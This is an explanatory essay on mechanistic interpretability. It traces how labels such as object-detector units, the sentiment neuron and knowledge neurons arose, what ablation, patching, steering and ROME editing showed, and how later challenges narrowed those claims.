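# How labels for neurons, attention heads and directions spread in interpretability research and persist after challenge

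## What a label claims and what evidence supports it

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what the parts of a trained network do. When they think they know what a part does, they usually give it a name, such as "knowledge neurons", "induction heads" or "truth directions".

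A label such as "knowledge neuron" names a component of a model, in this case a neuron, and implies a role for it, in this case storing knowledge. This role claim may be true, false, or true only for some inputs. Other researchers sometimes publish a challenge, which is a result or argument that the role claim is false, too broad or not shown by its evidence. After a challenge, some labels change and others keep their original sense. Persistence doesn't prove a mistake, because the challenge may be weaker than the work it disputes.

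### Neurons, heads and directions

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the output of every earlier layer. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every attention head and neuron takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, which makes the stream a shared channel between layers, though it does no processing of its own. *The Communication Map of a Transformer*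 (2026) charts the possible connections between heads and neurons.

An attention head moves information from one token to another. For token *i* it computes a set of weights *A*<sub>ij</sub> over the available tokens *j*, known as the attention pattern, and then adds this to the stream:

*h*(*x*)<sub>i</sub> = *W*<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> *W*<sub>V</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>

The weights *A* determine which tokens the information comes from. The matrices *W*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub> determine what information moves and in what form it arrives. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can treat one head as a unit and remove it without changing the others in that layer.

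In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define a neuron as one intermediate dimension of a feed-forward layer, the kind of layer that follows attention. A neuron processes one token at a time, passing a weighted sum of its inputs through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so one short label often does not fit.

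A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, along with the matrices that use it, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no special reason to expect a property to correspond to a single entry of the activation vector, and researchers look for combinations of entries instead.

In a residual stream with only three dimensions, sentences with singular and plural subjects might differ along the direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. If the vector after "The keys to the cabinet" is (3, 1, 2), its projection onto *d* is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. If the vector after "The key to the cabinet" is (−2, −1, 2), its projection is −2.0. The projection is positive for the plural subject and negative for the singular one, and the third entry doesn't affect it because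 *d* is 0 there. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, supply thousands of candidate directions.

### How a head gets its name

Suppose a researcher is studying a model that correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Attention head 3 in layer 7, usually written L7H3, looks interesting. The head and its results are invented, but the methods and their weaknesses are real.

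The researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model and collects the ones on which L7H3 produces its largest output. Nearly all have plural subjects, and the attention pattern runs from the last word before the verb back to the subject, so the researcher labels it "plural head". Much labelling starts this way, though a language model now often reads the examples and writes the description. Such examples show which inputs activate a component most, but neither they nor the attention pattern show what the rest of the network does with its output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that early work took attention weights as a sign of causal importance until Serrano and Smith showed in 2019 that this sign is unreliable.

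The next piece of evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. Here the probe uses the output of L7H3 to predict whether the subject is singular or plural, and it is right on 96% of new sentences. The head's output therefore contains information about number, but the rest of the model may not use it. Perhaps L7H3 copies the whole noun forward, including its number, for some other purpose, and no later layer depends on the number.

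To find out whether the head matters, the researcher ablates it, replacing its output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. With L7H3 ablated, the model picks the right verb 70% of the time instead of 95%. The head contributes something the model uses, but ablation removes everything the head contributes, so the drop in accuracy could come from losing any part of it.

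A small drop in performance after removing a head would have been just as hard to interpret. Networks sometimes contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work, so an important head can look like a minor one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", saves the output of L7H3, and inserts it into a run on "The key to the cabinet". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the head's output was sufficient to produce the plural verb in that setting. To test whether the original output was necessary, the researcher inserts the output from the singular sentence into a run on the plural one and checks whether "are" is still more likely than "is".

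Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two experiments are not symmetric. Suppose the plural verb requires both L7H3 and a second head. Inserting the plural output of L7H3 alone then changes nothing, while spoiling it breaks the behaviour. If either head alone is enough, inserting the plural output produces the plural verb and spoiling it has no effect. A researcher who runs the experiment in only one direction can overlook a head that matters, or attribute a behaviour to one head when two contribute to it.

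Even a successful patching experiment has limits. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate one with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head moves "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Patching the neuron alone restores the right answer, even though the neuron depends on the head, because its saved activation already includes the head's contribution. The saved output of L7H3, in layer 7, likewise includes whatever the earlier layers computed. Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. "Key" and "keys" differ in spelling as well as number, so the effect could come from either. The result also may not hold for kinds of sentences the researcher did not try.

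Even if L7H3 passes the patching test in both directions on a wide range of sentences, other routes through the network may still be able to produce the same verb. The result supports calling L7H3 "a head that can supply the plural". Calling it "the plural head" also implies that it is the only one, which no patching experiment on a single head can establish.

The last common method is steering. The researcher averages the head's output over plural sentences, subtracts the average over singular ones, and adds a multiple of the resulting direction *d* to the residual stream. In the three-dimensional example, adding 5*d* to the singular vector (−2, −1, 2) gives (1, 3, 2), and the projection rises from −2 to 3. The model then outputs "The key to the cabinet are". The researcher can now control the verb, but the model may not ordinarily use that direction to produce the verb.

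Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how patching along a direction can change a model's output as intended, but through a route the model was not using. For the patch to work, activations along the direction must differ between the two prompts and affect later computation. Unrelated parts of the direction can meet these two requirements. One part tracks the property being studied but has no influence on the output, while the other can influence the output but is dormant on ordinary inputs. Patching along their combination activates the dormant part. Barez and colleagues caution that even when a direction does play a part in making a model refuse or accept requests, it need not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

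### When the tests disagree

A component that passes the easier tests may still fail the harder ones. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined this in attention heads from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The hardest test moved a head's activity from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another, to see whether the operation moved with it.

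One attention head in the model Qwen could naturally have been labelled a "time-addition head" until a control experiment showed that its effect was not specific to addition. Removing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. Probes could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's original activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then patched that head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But a control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head's activity had changed the prompt's general context without transferring addition itself.

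None of the heads Quirke tested passed cleanly. This is good evidence that passing the easier tests does not guarantee passing the harder one, but weaker evidence that the heads lack their proposed roles. The full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and problem type. Quirke also had no positive example of a real attention head carrying an operation in this way, so the method might miss one. The equivalent test for L7H3 would move its output into a sentence with a quite different structure and use a control sentence that shares the target's number.

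*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) organises these kinds of evidence with a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here, *h* is the output of L7H3 and *y* is whether the model produces "are".

- Association: *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*). The head's output predicts the verb. Inspection and probing reach this far.
- Intervention: *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) differs from *p*(*y*). Setting the head's output to some value *h̃* changes the verb, on average over the tested prompts. Ablation, patching and steering belong here.
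- Counterfactual: in this particular sentence, where the model wrongly wrote "is", a different output from L7H3 would have produced "are".

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues apply this rule to much published work. In a pilot count, they judged that about half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence.

The place of necessity on the ladder is less settled. Heimersheim and Nanda treat it as something patching can test across a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual claim about a single input, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the head changes. Backup heads give their view some force, even though a researcher can rerun the same sentence with one activation altered. If another head takes over when L7H3 fails, whether L7H3 was necessary depends on whether the researcher allows that head to respond.

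### Warnings about names

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised other AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who does this "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He proposed that researchers call the main loop "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* retells another of McDermott's examples, in which a program's record that happiness is a state of mind seems to lose most of its meaning once STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073.

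In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) object to technical terms with a suggestive everyday meaning, "sneaking in connotations without the need to argue for them." They would still allow such language, which can be a source of ideas when authors qualify it properly. But they argue that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later papers must either adopt it or replace it, and both choices confuse readers. They also describe how terms drift in meaning. For example, "deconvolution" entered deep learning in a paper that did address deconvolution, then spread to a broader family of networks that do something else.

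McDermott's programmers named a part before it had done anything. Interpretability researchers choose a name like "plural head" after observing something, so the name is rarely empty, but it can imply more than they observed. McDermott's test of replacing the label with a meaningless name still helps, and the field already has such names, like "L7H3". The finding "L7H3 is most active on plural subjects, and removing it lowers accuracy from 95% to 70%" is complete without the label. But "The model knows the subject is plural because the plural head fires" loses nearly all its content when "L7H3" replaces "plural head". The test exposes claims that rest on the name alone, but it cannot show whether a claim with evidence behind it is true.

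### What a challenge can do to a label

A successful challenge can refute the role claim outright. It might show that accuracy fell only because of the unnatural zeros the researcher inserted, and that L7H3 has no effect on the verb under any better test. Probably more often, a challenge narrows the claim by showing that L7H3 supplies the plural in simple statements but not in questions or long relative clauses.

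It can also split the claim when one label covers several statements, some of which could be true while others are false. For example, L7H3 may well locate the subject while a different head determines the form of the verb. Or it can assign the role to another kind of component. If many heads and neurons each add a little to a "plural" direction in the residual stream, and later layers depend on the total, the role belongs to the direction, and L7H3 is one of many contributors.

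The harm in keeping an old label depends on whether later work refuted it or narrowed it. A paper that cites "the plural head" after the label has been refuted repeats an error, but if the label was only narrowed to simple statements, the citation may still be accurate in a paper about simple statements.

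## Early named neurons: object detectors and the sentiment neuron

Researchers were naming neurons before transformers existed, mostly units in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images. A unit in a CNN applies one learned filter at every position of an image, so its activation is a map of where the filter responds and how strongly. In 2014 a group at MIT reported that some of these units were "object detectors", and in 2017 OpenAI announced a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. Both labels drew challenges, but part of each claim about a neuron's role survived.

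### Naming units from their strongest images

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained on 2.4 million images to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training data contained no object labels. The researchers first removed objects one by one from correctly classified images until the network misclassified them. In 87% of the bedroom images, the bed was still there at that point. The network evidently used objects to recognise scenes, so the researchers looked for units that responded to objects.

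For each unit, the researchers selected the images that activated it most from a set of about 200,000. To find which part of an image was responsible, they covered small patches at about 5,000 positions, one at a time, and recorded how the activation changed. Crowd workers then looked at the top 60 images, cropped to the relevant region, named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, the cut-off for the analysis.

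In one late layer of 256 units, 15 detected buildings and six detected lamps, each responding to a different type of lamp. The objects with the most units were largely those that best distinguish one scene from another (a correlation of 0.84). But 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues said they could not rule out that the network combined objects with other kinds of representation.

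Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They assembled images in which people or software had labelled the pixels with 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. If *M* is the area above the threshold and *L* is the area labelled with some concept, the unit's score for that concept, added up over the images, is

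IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

or "intersection over union". The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04. That is a low bar. If the unit and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 is enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. But high scores are often impossible, because the unit can highlight so little. For a concept that fills 10% of all pixels, even a unit that highlighted nothing else could score only 0.05.

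Crowd workers accepted 71% of these automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, reports that the workers confirmed descriptions for 194 units in the last convolutional layer, 114 of them for objects.

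The best evidence that the names fit individual units rather than arbitrary directions came from Bau and colleagues, who rotated one layer by replacing its 256 units with 256 random combinations of them that together carry exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so single units line up with nameable concepts far better than arbitrary directions do. The rotation could not show whether the network needs this alignment, and a network adjusted to read the rotated layer would classify images just as well.

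### What the strongest images leave out

Both methods look only at the top of a unit's range. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 images show a lamp, and that an invented unit activates on 10,000 of them, of which 1,500 show a lamp and 8,500 do not. Of the 100 images that activate it most, 85 show lamps. Anyone who looks at those 100 will call it a lamp detector, yet 85% of the images it responds to have no lamp in them. Different measures of selectivity give this one unit very different scores:

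| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Lamps among the top 100 images | 85% |
| Class selectivity | Average activation on lamp images (6.0) and on the rest (0.4) | (6.0 − 0.4) / (6.0 + 0.4) = 0.88 |
| Recall | Lamp images that activate the unit | 1,500 / 2,000 = 75% |
| Informedness | Recall minus the share of other images that activate it | 0.75 − 0.09 = 0.66 |
| Share of responses that are correct | Lamps among all the images that activate it | 1,500 / 10,000 = 15% |
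| Recall at perfect precision | Lamp images stronger than every other image, if the fifth strongest shows a candle | 4 / 2,000 = 0.2% |

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied measures like these to more than 5,000 units in the image classifier AlexNet, using 721,536 images that it classified correctly. Of the 2,239 units examined in its last hidden layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. But the highest recall at perfect precision for any unit in the model was 8%. No unit responded more strongly to every image of one class than to all other images, although some units in small recurrent networks trained to remember lists of words are that selective.

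One unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of 98%. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the data, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold to the best compromise between including monarchs and excluding other images captured more monarchs, but more than 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else.

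That last figure partly reflects how rare monarchs were, at about one in 580 images. If a unit responded to every monarch and to just 10% of the other images, about 98% of its responses would still be false alarms. A later layer could get useful evidence from such a unit by combining it with others. But the unit's response alone would not be enough to identify a monarch, although the label "monarch detector" suggests it would.

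Gale and colleagues also examined three units that Network Dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors in their networks. The units' precision was 0%, 27% and 53%, although all three were more active on average for images of buses than for other images. The test was somewhat unfair because they counted an image as a bus only if its ImageNet category was a type of bus, so a response to a bus in the background of another picture counted as an error, whereas Network Dissection had scored the units on labelled pixels.

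Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable requires that, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the threshold in the table, the invented lamp unit has more hits (1,500) than misses (500) but fewer hits than false alarms (8,500). Gale and colleagues' results narrow the claim about a unit's role to something like "a unit whose strongest responses are mostly to lamps", without making the original observation false.

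### Whether selective units matter to the network

A unit that responds to one class far more than to any other may still contribute little to the network's performance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured each unit's class selectivity with the formula in the second row of the table, taking the class that activates the unit most. They ablated units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity barely predicted the increase in error (rank correlation 0.095). In a CNN for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though most of this effect came from the early layers. In a large ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating others.

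Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods which interpret a network through its highly selective units "may be misleading", but they noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features in general. The lamp units covered by the 2014 label fall outside what they tested, because a scene network's classes are places such as bedrooms and galleries, and a lamp is a feature.

Zhou and colleagues replied within months, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. Ablating one unit hardly changes overall accuracy but can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes, and the unit's selectivity predicts that loss reasonably well. Overall accuracy can hide such losses: in a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing 30 percentage points on one class lowers it by only 0.03 points. The reply is weaker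 as a defence of particular names, because the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the unit is selective for, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Accuracy on other classes can also rise to compensate.

Leavitt and Morcos thought that ablation could not settle the dispute. If several units carry the same information, removing one shows little, much as backup heads can hide the importance of an attention head. Ablation also disturbs a network that trained with the unit in place, so it cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units at all. They therefore changed the training objective to

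loss = classification loss − α × (average class selectivity)

A negative α discourages selectivity during training, and a positive α rewards it. In one network, cutting average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a second, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, and at the highest strength the first network's accuracy fell to about 25%. They also checked that the networks had not simply moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units.

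This is strong evidence that image classifiers can work without class-selective units, but weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which have these units and may have come to depend on them. Leavitt and Morcos limit their conclusion to CNNs that classify images. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues more broadly that studying class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how a network functions.

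Later work offered a possible explanation for why neurons become selective. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) combine these results into a short history in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper calling for more study of how networks train. They write that selective neurons seemed promising for interpretability until researchers showed that the neurons damage performance and are a remnant of early training, which made selectivity "a side effect of the training process".

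That history is too harsh on the original label. Biderman and colleagues cite the 2014 paper for neurons that activate for specific output classes, but its best-known units responded to lamps and buildings, which were not output classes because the network classified scenes. The citation therefore extends a challenge to class-selective neurons to object detectors as well. Class selectivity also harms performance less generally than they suggest. In Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, reducing it improved accuracy in one of three networks, while accuracy in the other two stayed the same or fell slightly.

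The label has kept its original sense in teaching. Slides for a computer vision course at Georgia Tech in autumn 2025 explain the 2014 method, show a lamp unit with a precision of 84%, and conclude that object detectors emerge in a CNN that learns to classify scenes. The text of the slides mentions neither Morcos nor Gale, though the lecturer may have done so aloud. The slides report the 2014 paper accurately, but a student could still conclude that 84% of the unit's responses are to lamps, when the figure describes only the 60 images that activated it most strongly.

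### The sentiment neuron

The best-known named neuron in a language model, the sentiment neuron, came from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. The network was an LSTM, a design that predates the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and updates a running state, which here had 4,096 units. They then trained a probe on the final state to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe relied on surprisingly few units, and most heavily on one.

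The distribution of this unit's activations on IMDB film reviews had two clear peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that the unit represented "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis". When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the model wrote, the model produced reviews with that sentiment, although the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences. They called the neuron the "sentiment unit". The company's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (OpenAI, 2017), used the name that lasted and credited the neuron with "almost all of the sentiment signal".

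Donnelly and Roegiest tested this claim in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). Using OpenAI's released model, they trained classifiers on all the neurons, on all but the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The results on four sets of reviews were as follows:

| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
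|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and raised it slightly on the Stanford data. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and trained a classifier on each. Most beat the sentiment neuron. If they drew from all 4,096 neurons, only about 24 of the sets would have contained the sentiment neuron, too few to explain the result.

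These numbers are compatible with those of Radford and colleagues, and the mistake was in the inference drawn from them. The other 4,095 neurons add only half a point to what one neuron achieves, which could be because they contain little information about sentiment or because they contain much the same information as that neuron. Only removing the neuron could distinguish these explanations, and doing so showed that the information was also present elsewhere.

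So sentiment can be classified without the neuron, and the neuron does not hold nearly all of the model's information about sentiment. It still clearly tracks sentiment. On every dataset, a classifier using only this neuron's value scores within about 3 points of one using all 4,096 values, which is remarkable even though 100 random values usually do better. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own model and again found a strongly predictive neuron, this time with the signs for positive and negative reversed.

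Their experiment also did not test whether the LSTM needs the neuron to predict the next character, because they removed the neuron from the inputs to a classifier and left it in place in the LSTM. The finding that fixing the neuron's value changes the tone of the text still stands.

In another test, they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford data, and the accuracy of the classifier with all 4,096 neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The final state mostly reflects the last thing the model has read, so the word "sentiment" needs qualifying. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

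### From a neuron to a direction

By 2023, researchers were looking for a direction that represents sentiment in transformers. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short film reviews by filling a template with positive or negative words, then used five methods to find a direction that separates the positive reviews from the negative ones. The simplest method takes the difference between two averages, as in the steering example. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. None of the five lay along just a few entries of the activation vector, so no single entry could be called the sentiment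 neuron.

Tigges and colleagues tested this direction more thoroughly than anyone had tested the neuron. They ran Pythia on real film reviews that it classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points, because the model collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it.

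Patching, which here meant swapping activity along a direction between a positive and a negative review, gave more mixed results. Using the best direction reversed the model's answer every time on the template reviews, but only 53.5% of the time on real reviews. Directions from simpler methods reversed it on 12% to 17% of real reviews. The best direction came from a method that searches for whatever changes the output most. Tigges and colleagues warn that this method may overfit or push activations outside their normal range. They also suspect that their direction could split into several more specific ones. Their evidence supports the label "a direction that carries much of the model's sentiment information" better than "the sentiment direction".

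In their review of earlier work, Tigges and colleagues write that Radford and colleagues found "a sentiment neuron which implies a linear representation of sentiment". This is correct because a neuron is a special case of a direction, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. It is also a weaker claim than the 2017 original because it omits the idea that the neuron holds almost all of the sentiment information. Tigges and colleagues do not cite Donnelly and Roegiest, but the omission does little harm because they rely on the part of the original claim that survived.

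Leavitt and Morcos cite the 2017 result as a well-known example of the appeal of single neurons, and cite Donnelly and Roegiest's finding alongside it. Although Gale and colleagues have doubts about object detectors, they list the 2017 result among the reports of selective units in larger recurrent networks and propose testing such units with the same measures they had used on AlexNet.

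## Knowledge neurons and the storage of facts

A language model that completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa" learned the association in training, so its weights must store it in some form. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues reported tracing such a fact to a handful of neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. This is a stronger label than "sentiment neuron", because it implies that the neuron is where the model stores a fact and not just that it tracks something as the model reads. Storage is also harder to test, since removing a neuron can show that an answer depends on it without showing that the fact is stored there.

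### Feed-forward layers as memories

The idea builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues compared these layers to a lookup table. In the simplest design, a feed-forward layer has two matrices, and each neuron *i* has one vector in each: a key *k*<sub>i</sub> in the first and a value *v*<sub>i</sub> in the second. If *x* is the residual stream at some token and *f* is the nonlinear function, the layer adds the following to the stream:

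FF(*x*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(*k*<sub>i</sub> · *x*) *v*<sub>i</sub>

The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to *x*, and the value determines what it writes. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention heads. Geva and colleagues found that many keys respond to simple patterns a person can describe, such as phrases that refer to a period of time and end with "a". The matching values shift the probabilities of the next token.

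The formula is true of any layer with this design, even one with random weights, so it cannot show that the layer stores facts. Experiments are needed to test whether the keys pick out subjects like Canada and whether the values supply answers like Ottawa.

### How the neurons got their name

Dai and colleagues treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. They worked with BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, reused the method and set out its steps. Each neuron gets an attribution score for each prompt:

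α = *w̄* ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *P*′(γ*w̄*) dγ

Here *w̄* is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, *P*(*w*) is the probability of the right answer when the researcher holds the neuron at *w*, and *P*′ is the slope of that function. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation rises from 0 to *w̄*, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. Since nothing else varies, the total is *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0), the amount by which zeroing the neuron lowers the answer's probability. If "Ottawa" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.30 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.10. The score is therefore a form of ablation and has the same limits.

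A neuron can score highly because of a prompt's wording, so researchers repeat the calculation on many phrasings of the same fact. Niu and colleagues kept the neurons that reached at least 20% of the maximum score on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusted the 70% cut-off in steps of five points until between two and five neurons remained. Dai and colleagues had also reported two to five neurons per fact. When the cut-off is adjusted to produce a count in that range, the small count is partly a product of the procedure.

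Dai and colleagues then set the chosen neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer fell, while other tokens were largely unaffected. The fall was largely to be expected, because the attribution score had already selected neurons whose removal lowers that probability, but the small effect on other tokens was useful new information.

### Tracing and rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues made a related claim about whole layers in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method for finding a fact, causal tracing, is a kind of activation patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which takes three runs of the model GPT-J:

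1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the encodings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back the saved activation at one token and one layer, or a window of neighbouring layers, and lets the model continue.

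The tracing effect of that location is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring one location raised the probability to 0.5, its effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability the noise had removed. Repeating the third step for every token and layer maps where the model carries information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues found large average effects in the early and middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject. They concluded that these layers recall the fact and that attention in the late layers copies it to the output. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second matrix *W* of one feed-forward layer.

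Suppose the researcher wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. Let *k* be the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of "Space Needle", and let *v*\* be an output that would make the model answer "Paris", which the researcher finds by optimisation. The new matrix is

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*) *u*<sup>T</sup> / (*u*<sup>T</sup>*k*)

Multiplying *W*<sub>new</sub> by *k* gives exactly *v*\* for any *u* that is not perpendicular to *k*. The added term is one column times one row, so it is a rank-one change.

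In a made-up layer with two neurons, the matrix *W* initially leaves every vector unchanged. The Space Needle produces the activations (1, 0), which lead to "Seattle", and the Eiffel Tower produces (0, 1), which lead to "Paris". With *u* = (1, 0), the edit changes *W* to a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The Space Needle now gives (0, 1), the output for Paris, and the Eiffel Tower still gives (0, 1). But a subject with activations (0.6, 0.8) used to give (0.6, 0.8) and now gives (0, 1.4). The edit also changes the outputs for other subjects whose activations overlap with the Space Needle's, so ROME uses statistics from a large set of texts to choose a *u* that changes those outputs as little as possible.

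ROME changes the output weights of many neurons in a layer at once. Its success would support the claim that a layer stores facts, but would not show that two to five neurons store any particular fact. Later papers often cite both results as support for a single "knowledge neuron thesis".

### Editing where the fact is not

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, then used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

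rewrite score = (*p*<sub>after</sub> − *p*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>before</sub>)

Edits at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, had an average success score of 99%. Tracing effects did not predict which edits would work best. Their correlation with edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. For many facts, tracing effects were strongest at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editors normally use, but editing those facts at layer 6 still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

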